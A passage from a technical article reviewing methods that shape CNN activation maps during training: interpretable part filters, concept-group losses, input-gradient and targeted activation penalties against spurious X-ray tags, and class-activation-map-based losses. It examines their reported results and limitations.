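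As with the speech recognisers, a network can lower this penalty just by rescaling its activations, though here it has to enlarge them. Doubling $C$ brings its position entropy close to zero, but doubling $S$ leaves about one bit because its two peaks remain equal. Training does seem to enlarge the activations. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, reports that filters in one network (VGG-16) had an average peak of 949 on their own category with the loss and 41 without it. But the loss also made the filters more selective, which rescaling alone can't do. Their peaks were 12 times as high on their own category as on others, compared with 3 times without the loss.

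### The mask, and two measures of a filter's meaning

The method changes the network's structure as well as its loss. Zhang and colleagues add one convolutional layer above the last existing one and apply the filter loss to both. After each of these two layers, a mask layer multiplies every map by the template centered on that map's most active cell and sets negative results to zero. On a map of 14 by 14 cells, at most 25 of the 196 cells stay nonzero. The network applies the mask to every image, during training and afterward.

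The researchers modified four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16) and tested them on three collections of animal photographs with body parts labelled by hand. They left out residual networks, whose skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

Zhang and colleagues' first measure, part interpretability, adapts network dissection, a protocol by Bau and colleagues that compares filters with labelled concepts. For each filter, the measure takes the strongest 0.5% of activations over all images and scales those cells up to regions of the image. A filter matches a body part if the intersection over union (IoU) of its region and the part exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.04 in the original protocol. The filter's score is the share of images in which it matches the part it matches most often.

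Location instability measures how consistently a filter responds to the same object part, without needing exact outlines of the parts. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, the distance between the filter's strongest response and the animal's head should vary little from image to image. Location instability is the standard deviation of that distance, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, averaged over all filters and several landmarks such as the head. It would fail for a snake, because the distance between a snake's head and tail isn't fixed.

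The 2018 paper compares the modified networks with ordinary ones that lack the extra layer. The extended version adds two controls: an ordinary network with one more ordinary layer, and a network with the mask but without the filter loss. These are the results on the Pascal VOC Part collection, for networks that each recognise one of six animals:

| Network | Part interpretability: ordinary | Full method | Location instability: ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask without filter loss | Full method |
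|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Both measures improve a lot. VGG-16's instability falls from 0.139 to 0.096, which means that on an image with a 300-pixel diagonal, the distance varies by about 29 pixels instead of 42. The other two collections show similar improvements. On 30 animal categories, VGG-16's instability falls from 0.144 to 0.085.

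### How much the filter loss contributes

In this table, nearly all of the improvement in location instability comes from the mask. Adding the filter loss changes little, and in VGG-16 it makes the result slightly worse. The mask doesn't move a map's peak, because the template is highest there, so the improvement must come from a change in what the filters learn. Later layers receive only the peak and its surroundings, so a filter is useful to them only if its peak falls on something informative.

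The loss has a larger effect in the lower of the two modified layers, where VGG-16's instability was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. The loss also concentrates the activation maps before masking. In VGG-16, 57% of the activation lay within the mask's area with the loss, compared with 37% without it. This is clear evidence that training achieved its own objective, since the loss penalises activation far from the peak.

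Neither paper reports part interpretability for a network with the mask alone, so we can't tell how much of that gain comes from the loss. The researchers computed the measure after applying the mask, which had already removed any response far from the peak. The measure also ignores most of a filter's activity because it counts only the strongest 0.5% of responses, which on a map of 14 by 14 cells is about one cell per image on average. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025), which selects filters to find matching points on objects, warns that seeing a filter's whole pattern requires also showing the images on which it responds weakly.

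The loss treats each filter separately, so many filters can respond to the same part. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters by hand, 75% of those in the horse network responded to the torso, and 56% of those in the cat network to the eyes. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues, including Zhang, object that the filters cover only small, ball-shaped areas. Their method sorts filters into groups and rewards similar maps within a group and different maps between groups. This allows regions of any shape, including background such as sky. At equal coverage of the image, its filters kept to one labelled region more consistently than those of the 2018 method. Ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than maps shuffled between images.

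### The effect on accuracy

Networks that recognise a single category became less accurate. VGG-16's accuracy on Pascal VOC Part fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, so it made more than three times as many errors. AlexNet's fell by 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues applied the 2018 method to a residual network, ResNet-18, and its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.3%. With their own method, its accuracy was 96.9%.

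In networks that distinguish all six animals, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M and from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall slightly. The ordinary networks in this comparison have one fewer layer, so the extra layer may account for some of the gain.

### Concept groups

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) uses no mask and doesn't restrict filters to object parts. It divides the filters of every layer into equal groups before training, each meant to represent one visual concept, which can be a colour or a texture. The loss terms it adds don't use class labels.

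The first term, the group activation loss, makes filters in a group respond in the same places. Each activation map is divided by its standard deviation, scaled and passed through a sigmoid, which gives a map $\psi$ of values between 0 and 1. The distance between two filters is then

$$D(\psi_a,\psi_b)=\frac{2\lVert\psi_a-\psi_b\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_a\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_b\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_a-\psi_b\rVert_1},$$

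where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. If the maps contain only zeros and ones, $D$ equals one minus their IoU. Two filters that each cover five cells and share four have a distance of 4/12, or 0.33. Because of the division by the standard deviation, rescaling a filter's activations doesn't lower this loss.

The spatial loss measures how far a filter's activity spreads from its centre $c$:

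$$L_s=\frac{\sum_j\psi_j\lVert j-c\rVert_2}{\sum_j\psi_j},\qquad c=\frac{\sum_j j\,\psi_j}{\sum_j\psi_j},$$

where $j$ runs over the positions in the map. Applied directly to the two example maps, it gives 0.28 cells for $C$ and 1.41 for $S$, whose centre lies where the filter doesn't respond at all.

The block norm replaces the usual penalty on large weights and doesn't involve activation maps. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each group, then adds up the results. This pushes whole groups towards zero, so that only a few groups keep large weights.

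Varshneya and colleagues follow the original network dissection protocol. Its test images come with pixel-level labels for many concepts of six kinds: objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The score of a layer is the number of different concepts that at least one of its filters matches, so ten filters for "car" count once. The table shows the totals over the layers tested and the accuracy of the networks:

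| Training data and network | Concepts: baseline | Block norm only | All three terms | Accuracy: baseline | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | 130 | 173 | 185 | 51.1% | 50.5% |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | 148 | 157 | 166 | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| Places365, VGG16 | 315 | – | 332 | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | 56.3% | 55.1% |
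| ImageNet, VGG16 | 259 | – | 266 | 71.8% | 70.6% |

Only the first row shows a large gain. The block norm alone accounts for 43 of its 55 additional concepts, and the belief about where filters should respond added the other 12. As with the speech recognisers, most of the gain came from a penalty that contains little or none of the belief. The researchers also downloaded the baseline networks, so differences in the training procedure may explain some of the gains. The paper reports an accuracy loss below one percent in each case, but its figures show a loss of 1.2 points on ImageNet.

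A test on artificial images supports the belief better. Each image contained two coloured shapes, and the network only had to detect whether one of them was a square, so the task did not require it to represent colour. With all three terms, the second layer had filters for 14 of the 15 possible colours, shapes and combinations, compared with 10 for an ordinary network.

### Whether the output depends on the filters

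A filter that responds to one part at one place is easier to name, but Zhang and colleagues also want people to be able to tell how much each part contributes to the network's score. In the first draft of the paper, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) imagine a network that gives an image a score of 0.7 for "bird" and a person who can attribute 0.4 of it to the head, 0.2 to the wing and 0.1 to the feet. This requires knowing how much each filter contributes to the output, which neither part interpretability nor location instability measures. Both tests also measure nearly the same property that the training encourages.

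The extended version of the paper tests single filters by classifying images as birds or other things using only one filter's highest activation. Accuracy averaged 82.4% for filters in the modified VGG-16 and 72.1% for ordinary filters. The modified network's filters therefore carry more information about the category on average, but the next layer could still give them almost no weight.

Removing filters is a more direct test. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains filters to represent whole classes instead of parts. The network learns which filters belong to which class, and an added loss penalises wrong answers when the classifier receives only the outputs of the predicted class's filters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 95.1% accurate. Its accuracy was 94.8% with only the class's own filters and 33.3% without them.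 In an ordinary network, removing a random group of filters lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 95.0%. A better comparison would remove the ordinary filters that respond most to the class.

One of their variants, which assigned filters to classes differently, shows why both halves of the test matter. The class's own filters were clearly labeled, and the network was 94.6% accurate using only them, but it was still 91.0% accurate without them. The network might also do almost as well without a part filter, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this by removing filters.

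Guo and colleagues' method also reduces accuracy more when there are more classes. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200. Zhang and colleagues predicted a similar problem for part filters, because each category gets only a few filters when many categories share a layer.

Two surveys from 2025, *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, still use the 2018 method and its compositional successor as examples of making filters interpretable through training. Other researchers look for parts without assigning them to filters. Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its regions with stored examples of parts. These networks have had the same trouble with repetition as the horse network. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*,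 Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) write that the prototypes usually focus on redundant concepts. They instead cluster the features of large pretrained vision models to find a set of distinct parts for each class, and they score the explanations for distinctiveness and comprehensiveness.

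## X-ray classifiers: penalising activations on misleading labels

X-ray images often carry short text tags. If the images of sick and healthy patients happen to have different tags, a classifier can learn to use the tag instead of the lungs to make its prediction. A person who notices this has a negative belief that the tag must not affect the prediction.

Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, turn this belief into a penalty on activation maps. (Dekai Zhang is not the Zhang who worked on the part filters in the previous section.) Their Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP) adds up the activations that lie over the tag in several layers. They designed it to replace an older penalty on input gradients, which had worked on small networks but often failed on the deeper ones they tried.

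### Right for the right reasons

The older method comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. With a mask $m$ for the irrelevant pixels, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_d\Big(m_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2,$$

where $x_d$ is the value of pixel $d$ and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. (The full loss also has an ordinary penalty on large weights.) The logarithm is essential. Probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their plain sum is always zero.

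In a two-class classifier, one tag pixel might raise the log-odds for pneumonia by 3 per unit of brightness. When the network is 95% sure of pneumonia, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that pixel is 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.95) = −2.7, so the pixel adds 2.7²λ ≈ 7.3λ to the loss. When the network is undecided, at 50%, the gradient is zero and the pixel adds nothing, although it affects the log-odds just as much.

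Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey 4-by-4-pixel patch in a random corner. In the training images, the brightness of the patch was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so it revealed the digit. In the test images, the brightness was random. A small fully connected network reached 55% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. With a penalty on the patches, its accuracy matched the level for ordinary digits. In a simpler task with coloured squares, 50 masked images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training step included some of them.

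The same penalty can find networks that rely on different pixels, even when nobody has drawn a mask. The researchers train a network, mark the pixels with the largest input gradients and train another network with a penalty on those pixels. On the digits with patches, the second network already reached the ordinary accuracy. A person still has to judge which network relies on the right features.

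The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. These second-order derivatives take a lot of computation. Ross and colleagues also argue that constraining a network's explanations will change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. Input gradients don't always do so, because they can be zero at an input that matters, as with the output in the first section that stops growing at 1. Similarly, a unit might output 1 for the tag "XYZ" and 0 for "ABC", even if the letters get slightly brighter or darker. Its input gradient is zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty while still passing the label on to the deeper layers.

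### Penalising activations at several depths

TAP penalises the unit's output instead of its slope. At each place in a layer, it adds up the activations of all filters, which gives one map $A^l$ for layer $l$. With $N$ penalised layers, the penalty is

$$D_{\text{TAP}}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}m^l_{ij}A^l_{ij},\qquad A^l_{ij}=\sum_c\mathrm{ReLU}(Z^l_{c,ij}),$$

where $Z^l_{c,ij}$ is the output of filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ before the ReLU, and $m^l$ is the mask at the size of that layer. This is the absolute-value penalty from the worked example in the first section, applied at several depths, and it needs no second-order derivatives.

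Zhang and colleagues resize the mask in two steps. They first enlarge the marked region by one pixel in each direction, because filters next to the tag also pick up part of it. They then average the mask over the area that each cell of the layer covers. Suppose a tag of 30 by 14 pixels lies in a corner of a 224-by-224 image, one pixel from both edges. The first step enlarges the marked region to 32 by 16 pixels. In ResNet-18, the first map they penalise has 56 by 56 cells, each covering 4 by 4 pixels, so the mask is 1 on 32 cells. The last map has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so the mask is 0.5 on the corner cell and zero everywhere else.

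Penalising several layers makes sense because a region can regain influence after one layer has suppressed it. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) addresses the same problem in a method for explaining networks, which involves no training penalty. The method hides part of an image from a network by setting that part's activations to zero at many points along the network, since any that remain would affect later layers.

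Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects low activations with zero input gradients. If training adjusts a layer's filters until the activations of all cells whose receptive fields include a given pixel are at a minimum, then a small change in that pixel no longer changes the layer's output. The proof uses the slope of an activation with respect to the filter's weights, which is the slope of the ReLU multiplied by the previous layer's activations. This product must be zero at a minimum. If the previous layer's activations are not zero, the slope of the ReLU must be zero, so the unit is switched off and small changes in its input don't affect its output.

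Training rarely meets these conditions in full. With 3 by 3 filters, a pixel affects 3 by 3 cells in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and, ignoring pooling, 27 by 27 after the thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16, so enlarging the mask by one pixel is enough only for the first layer. Training also minimises the total loss, not the activations alone, and a ReLU unit has the same slope at every positive activation, however small. TAP leaves out the outgoing weights, so a network can lower the penalty by rescaling, as in the speech recognisers.

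The better argument for TAP is that zero activations are a stronger condition than zero gradients. If every cell that receives input from the tag is zero for all tags, the next layer gets the same input whichever tag the image has. The detector for "XYZ" has a zero gradient, but TAP would penalise its activation of 1 in full.

### The permuted-tag test

Zhang and colleagues added the tags themselves so that they would know which signal was spurious. They used 5,232 chest X-rays of children, about two thirds of them with pneumonia, and wrote "ABC" on the healthy ones and "XYZ" on those with pneumonia. They also used 8,260 knee X-rays with five grades of osteoarthritis, and wrote a different three-letter tag on each grade. Finally, they reused the digits with grey patches. A network with two convolutional layers classified the digits, and three deeper networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121)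 classified the X-rays.

The researchers then tested every network twice. In one test, the tags matched the labels as they had in training. In the other, the researchers swapped the two chest tags, or assigned the knee tags and grey patches at random. A network that ignores the tags should give the same output in both tests. A network that gives every patient the same answer would also do this, so the results have to be good too.

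The chest results are F-scores, which combine the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia predictions that are correct (1 is perfect). The knee results are average errors, measured in grades, so lower is better. Each cell gives the average result over five training runs, first with matching tags and then with permuted tags. "Right for better reasons" extends Ross and colleagues' method by also considering how changes to the input would change the trained network.

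| Training | Chest: DenseNet-121 | Chest: ResNet-18 | Chest: VGG-16 | Knee: DenseNet-121 | Knee: ResNet-18 | Knee: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.942 / 0.943 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.916 / 0.913 | 0.610 / 0.600 | 0.596 / 0.602 | 0.490 / 0.490 |
| Tags, no penalty | 0.994 / 0.426 | 0.974 / 0.711 | 0.986 / 0.717 | 0.000 / 1.650 | 0.002 / 1.641 | 0.000 / 1.587 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.994 / 0.429 | 0.922 / 0.891 | 0.936 / 0.928 | 1.179 / 1.233 | 0.819 / 1.224 | 0.275 / 1.167 |
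| Right for better reasons | 0.952 / 0.922 | 0.927 / 0.923 | 0.974 / 0.825 | 0.763 / 1.322 | 0.258 / 1.304 | 0.410 / 1.422 |
| TAP | 0.941 / 0.945 | 0.926 / 0.923 | 0.930 / 0.922 | 0.597 / 0.623 | 0.595 / 0.607 | 0.399 / 0.587 |

Without a penalty, the networks grade knees almost perfectly when the tags match, but are off by about 1.6 grades when they don't. With TAP, five of the six networks do about as well on permuted tags as networks trained on clean images. The exception is VGG-16 on knees. Its error with matching tags is lower than the clean network's, which suggests it still uses the tags. Its results also vary a lot between runs.

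The older penalties work in some of the chest experiments, and on VGG-16 Ross and colleagues' method is slightly better than TAP. In the knee experiments, both older penalties fail with all three networks. On the digits, Ross and colleagues' method does better than TAP. With permuted patches, it reaches 98.7% accuracy and TAP 97.9%, compared with 81.9% without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TAP suits small networks less well because more of their weights are in fully connected layers, which TAP doesn't penalise.

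In another experiment, the brightness of a vertical stripe near the image edge indicated the label. TAP again protected the chest classifiers. It also helped a lot on knees, but DenseNet-121 still had an error of 0.53 with matching stripes and 0.85 with permuted ones. The clean network's error on permuted stripes was 0.62.

TAP also needs much less compute and memory than the other penalties. VGG-16 trained at 11.8 steps per second with TAP, 12.1 with no penalty and 2.6 with right for the right reasons, Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty. It needed 4.4 GB of memory with TAP or no penalty, and 9.7 GB with the input-gradient penalty. TAP saves the most time when somebody has to try many values of λ. For EfficientNet-B0, this search took 4 hours of GPU time with TAP, 50 with right for the right reasons and 140 with right for better reasons.

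### How the researchers chose λ

Zhang and colleagues picked the λ that gave the lowest loss on validation images with permuted tags. A hospital whose images all have matching tags has no such validation set. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ so that the two parts of the loss are about equal, which doesn't require one. In their experiments, a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference. It isn't clear that TAP would do as well under this rule. On chest images, the best λ was 10⁻³ for ResNet-18 and 10⁻⁷ for VGG-16.

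The search also explains one of the failures in the table. For DenseNet-121 on chest images, it selected a λ of 10⁻⁷ for Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, and the results are practically the same as with no penalty. Because the search didn't find a useful setting, this result is weak evidence of what a stronger penalty of this kind does to a deep network.

Anyone who knows where the tags are can create the missing validation images by painting over the tags or swapping them. They could also paint over the tags in the training images and do without a penalty, but Zhang and colleagues don't include this in their comparisons. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests a similar approach on artificial images in which the number of crosses determines the class, but the corner containing a box also reveals it.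 When all pixels outside the crosses were shuffled during training, the network then performed well on complete images with the box in the wrong corner. A penalty on input gradients stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Painting over the spurious signal is less attractive when it overlaps the part of the image that matters.

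### Tags in the maps

To see whether the tags had gone from the maps, Zhang and colleagues took the strongest quarter of each map and measured how much of the tag lay inside it. A map that ranked places at random would score 0.25. These are the results for VGG-16 on knees:

| Training | Input gradient | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
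| Tags, no penalty | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TAP | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Ross and colleagues' penalty almost removed the tag from the input gradient, but the whole tag is still among the strongest activations in the last map. The permuted-tag test confirms that this network depends on the tags, since its error rises from 0.275 to 1.167. The input gradient therefore matches the belief even though the network still violates it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as spurious signals re-emerging in deeper layers, although in this network the tag is prominent from the first map on.

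High activation on a tag doesn't prove that a network relies on it. The network trained on clean images also responds strongly to the letters in its first three maps, and only its last map differs clearly from the untreated network's. Viviano and colleagues observed something similar with attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. A network they trained on shuffled backgrounds still had high values on the box in the corner, although it classified the images correctly.

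Low values can also mislead. In the untreated DenseNet-121 on chest images, only 8% of the tag lies in the strongest quarter of the input gradient, less than the 25% expected by chance. The input gradients alone would suggest that this network ignores the tags, yet swapping the tags lowers the F-score from 0.994 to 0.426. The last activation map is a better guide here, with 88% of the tag in its strongest quarter.

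For networks trained with TAP, the permuted-tag test is better evidence than a clean activation map, because the penalty directly trains the network to produce clean maps. Zhang and colleagues did not ask radiologists or anyone else to use the maps.

### Masks from a teacher network, and random masks

Marking every tag by hand takes time, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to produce the masks automatically. They trained a teacher, a ResNet-18, on a small set of clean images equal in size to 10% or 1% of the training data. They then calculated the teacher's input gradients on the images with tags, scaled them from 0 to 1, and marked pixels with values below a threshold as irrelevant. The teacher was not trained on tags that reveal the label, so it would not have learned to rely on them.

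With a threshold of 0.01, this worked well on chest images. DenseNet-121 had an F-score of 0.935 on permuted tags with masks from the 1% teacher, almost the same as with exact masks, although the teacher's own F-score was only 0.668. The networks may need to learn little more from the teacher than that corners don't matter. A simple check would be to use a mask that covers the border of every image.

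The control with random masks shows how much of the gain depends on marking the right places. These are F-scores on chest images with swapped tags:

| Network | No penalty | TAP, random masks | TAP, 1% teacher | TAP, exact masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.426 | 0.302 | 0.935 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.711 | 0.666 | 0.898 | 0.923 |
| VGG-16 | 0.717 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.922 |

Random masks left DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 dependent on the tags, so the improvement in these two models depends on the belief. For VGG-16, random masks brought most of the improvement. On the digits, they brought almost all of it. Accuracy on permuted patches was 96.1% with random masks, 96.5% with masks from the 1% teacher and 81.9% without a penalty. As with the speech recognisers, part of the benefit doesn't depend on the belief.

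Masks from a teacher were much less reliable on knee X-rays. DenseNet-121 had an error of 0.78 on permuted tags with the 1% teacher, compared with 0.62 with exact masks. VGG-16 kept using the tags, with an error of 0.21 when they matched and 0.89 when they didn't. ResNet-18 was hardly affected by the tags but had an error of about 1.15 in every test. A higher threshold, which marks more of both the tag and the joint, made the results worse. At a threshold of 0.1, ResNet-18 had an error of about 1.245 on all test images, probably because it gave every knee the same grade.

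The older penalties performed worse with these masks, and some of their training runs failed altogether. A method called attention transfer uses the same teacher without a mask, training the new network to copy the teacher's full activation pattern. Its results were close to TAP's in most of the chest experiments. On knee X-rays with permuted tags, it did better than TAP with ResNet-18 and worse with the other two networks.

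Choosing λ is a bigger problem here than with exact masks. The teacher is meant to spare people the work of finding the tags, but the researchers could permute the tags in the validation images only because they knew where the tags were.

### Shortcuts without a fixed place

A tag in a corner is an easy case because it covers about 2% of the image and overlaps nothing a doctor needs. In *SpurBreast* (2025), a study of breast MRI scans, classifiers learned to use the scanner's magnet strength, labelling all images from 1.5-tesla scanners as showing a tumour and all images from 3-tesla scanners as healthy. Magnet strength affects the whole image, so a mask can't isolate it.

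Viviano and colleagues had already found signs of this problem with masks drawn by medical experts. They trained networks on images in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of view, then changed that correlation in the test images. Penalties that used the masks improved test performance, but the networks whose maps agreed best with the experts did not reliably perform best. They conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be located in a particular part of the image.

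More recent work on medical images often separates kinds of information instead of regions of the image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) trains classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in data where the diagnosis is correlated with the patient's sex. The networks keep information about the disease and about sex in separate groups of units, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the groups. Combining this method with a rebalanced training set gave the best results. Penalties on explanations are mentioned as an alternative but not tested. *MIMM-X* (Fay, 2025) also penalises dependence between groups of features. Its evaluation is similar to the permuted-tag test, with one test set that keeps the spurious correlation, one that reverses it and one that has none.

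A penalty can also target a concept wherever it appears. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, study classifiers for collapsed lungs. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The tube runs across the chest and its path varies, so a mask over it would also penalise activations on the lung. They instead look for a concept direction, a direction in a layer's activation space along which activations vary with the presence of a drain, and penalise how much the network's output depends on it.

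In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Fel and colleagues divided patients into four groups by disease and drain, and measured accuracy in the worst group. This was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% after training on balanced data. The penalty closed most of this gap when it used a direction calculated from X-rays labelled for drains. They also had a language model pick out the classifier's internal features that seemed unrelated to the disease, including text printed on the image. Penalties based on these features matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases.

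These figures are uncertain because each group in the test set has only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's result by four percentage points. Fel and colleagues also chose their settings on validation data with equal numbers of patients in all four groups, so, like Zhang and colleagues, they needed a set of images without the spurious correlation.

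## Maps that add up to the prediction: training on the foreground only

The penalty on X-ray tags acts on activations inside the network, so later layers can compensate for it. Other methods penalise the numbers the network adds up to produce its answer. Jinen Setpal, a researcher at Purdue University, developed a loss of this kind after a small experiment with an ordinary CAM penalty.

### Orcas and leopards

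In the talk *Interpretability Tools as Feedback Loops*, Setpal (2023) describes a small convolutional network trained to tell 89 pictures of orcas from 188 of leopards. It classified nearly all training and validation images correctly but only 59.4% of the test images. According to the project's code page, DagsHub's *Interpretability Tools as Feedback Loops*, Setpal chose the test images to mislead the network, with leopards against blue backgrounds and orcas against unusual ones. In the CAM for a leopard picture, the high values were outside the leopard.

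The animal is usually in the middle of the training pictures, so Setpal used the belief that evidence in the map should come from the centre. Setpal multiplied the CAM by an upside-down Gaussian, which is low in the middle and rises sharply towards the edges, and added the average of the result to the loss as a penalty.

Setpal presented a new CAM for the leopard, made after the network was trained with the penalty, as a success. The slides give no test accuracy for the penalised network, and the code page says only that this network tended to do better over many runs. The test set was probably also small, since 59.4% matches 19 correct answers out of 32. The experiment is therefore evidence of little beyond better alignment.

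The network also has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so the cells of a map may not add up to the score. A clean map may therefore have little to do with the answer.

### Maps that sum to a score, and to a difference of scores

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, define a map with an exact sum for any network that ends in a single fully connected layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each activation map before it multiplies. HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell:

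$$R^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij},\qquad y^c=\sum_{i,j}R^c_{ij}+b_c.$$

Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th activation map of the last convolutional layer, and $b_c$ is the constant bias. The sum is exact because the gradient at each cell is the final layer's weight for that cell.

Suppose there is one filter and two cells, with activations of 1 and 3 and weights of 3 and −1. The cells contribute 3 and −3 to the score, and HiResCAM shows these values. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, which is 1, so it shows 1 and 3 and gives the higher value to the cell that lowers the score.

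Draelos and Carin prove that in a network with global average pooling, HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, matches CAM up to a constant factor. Their result applies to ResNet-50, the network used in most of the experiments below.

A map that sums to one class's score can still mislead, because the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Setpal (2024), in *Crossing Cross-Entropy*, a set of slides, therefore subtracts one class's map from another's and calls the result a ContrastiveCAM. For the true class $t$ and another class $c$, it is

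$$\Delta^{tc}_{ij}=R^t_{ij}-R^c_{ij},\qquad \sum_{i,j}\Delta^{tc}_{ij}=y^t-y^c,$$

if we leave out the biases.

A network can avoid a penalty on one class's map without changing its predictions. Suppose a water background adds 3 to the score for "waterbird" and 1 to the score for "landbird". A penalty on the waterbird map would apply to the 3, but the network can subtract 3 from both maps at those cells, leaving 0 and −2. The background still favours "waterbird" by 2, and every probability is the same as before. The difference map is 2 at those cells both before and after the subtraction.

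*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) shows examples of this in a ResNet-50 trained with an older method that penalises Grad-CAM maps. In these examples, the HiResCAMs lie on the object, but the difference maps show that the background determines the prediction, which is wrong.

### Putting the mask inside the loss

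Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It depends only on score differences, so we can write it with difference maps:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq t}\exp\big(-\sum_{i,j}\Delta^{tc}_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

The loss now has a separate entry for every place in the image. Let $h$ be a mask with ones on the foreground and zeros on the background. The modified loss keeps the foreground entries and replaces each background entry with its absolute value, counted against the true class:

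$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq t}\exp\big(-\sum_{i,j}h_{ij}\Delta^{tc}_{ij}+\sum_{i,j}(1-h_{ij})\,|\Delta^{tc}_{ij}|\big)\Big).$$

In a two-class example, the difference map adds up to 2 on the foreground and has a single background cell with a value of 1. Ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.049, and the modified loss is log(1 + e⁻²⁺¹) = 0.313. If the background cell falls to zero, both losses become 0.127, so the ordinary loss rises and the modified loss falls. A background value of −1 would give 0.313 under both losses, so the modified loss treats helpful background as if it were equally harmful.

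There is no λ to choose, and since the penalised values are the terms of the score, no later layer can compensate for reducing them. But training can lower this loss without removing the background. If every score doubles, the example becomes 4 on the foreground and 2 on the background, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127, the same as for an empty background, even though the background still supplies a third of the total. With 10 and 5, the loss is 0.007, and further training does almost nothing to reduce the background.

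### First results

In Setpal's 2024 slides, validation accuracy on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, was 51.5% with the modified loss and 5.2% with cross-entropy. On Dogs v Cats, a separate collection used to test generalisation, accuracy was 83.4% with the modified loss and 77.0% with cross-entropy. These figures are not peer-reviewed, and the slides give one number per method on each collection.

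We can learn little from the Pets comparison, because the baseline had barely learned the task. Its accuracy was 5.1% even on the training images, and its validation loss was 3.605, close to the 3.611 of a network that gives all 37 breeds the same probability. Something in the training setup evidently failed. The network trained with the modified loss did learn, but it memorised a great deal, with 96.9% accuracy on the training images and 51.5% on new ones. Setpal listed this gap among the open questions.

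### Tests with changed backgrounds

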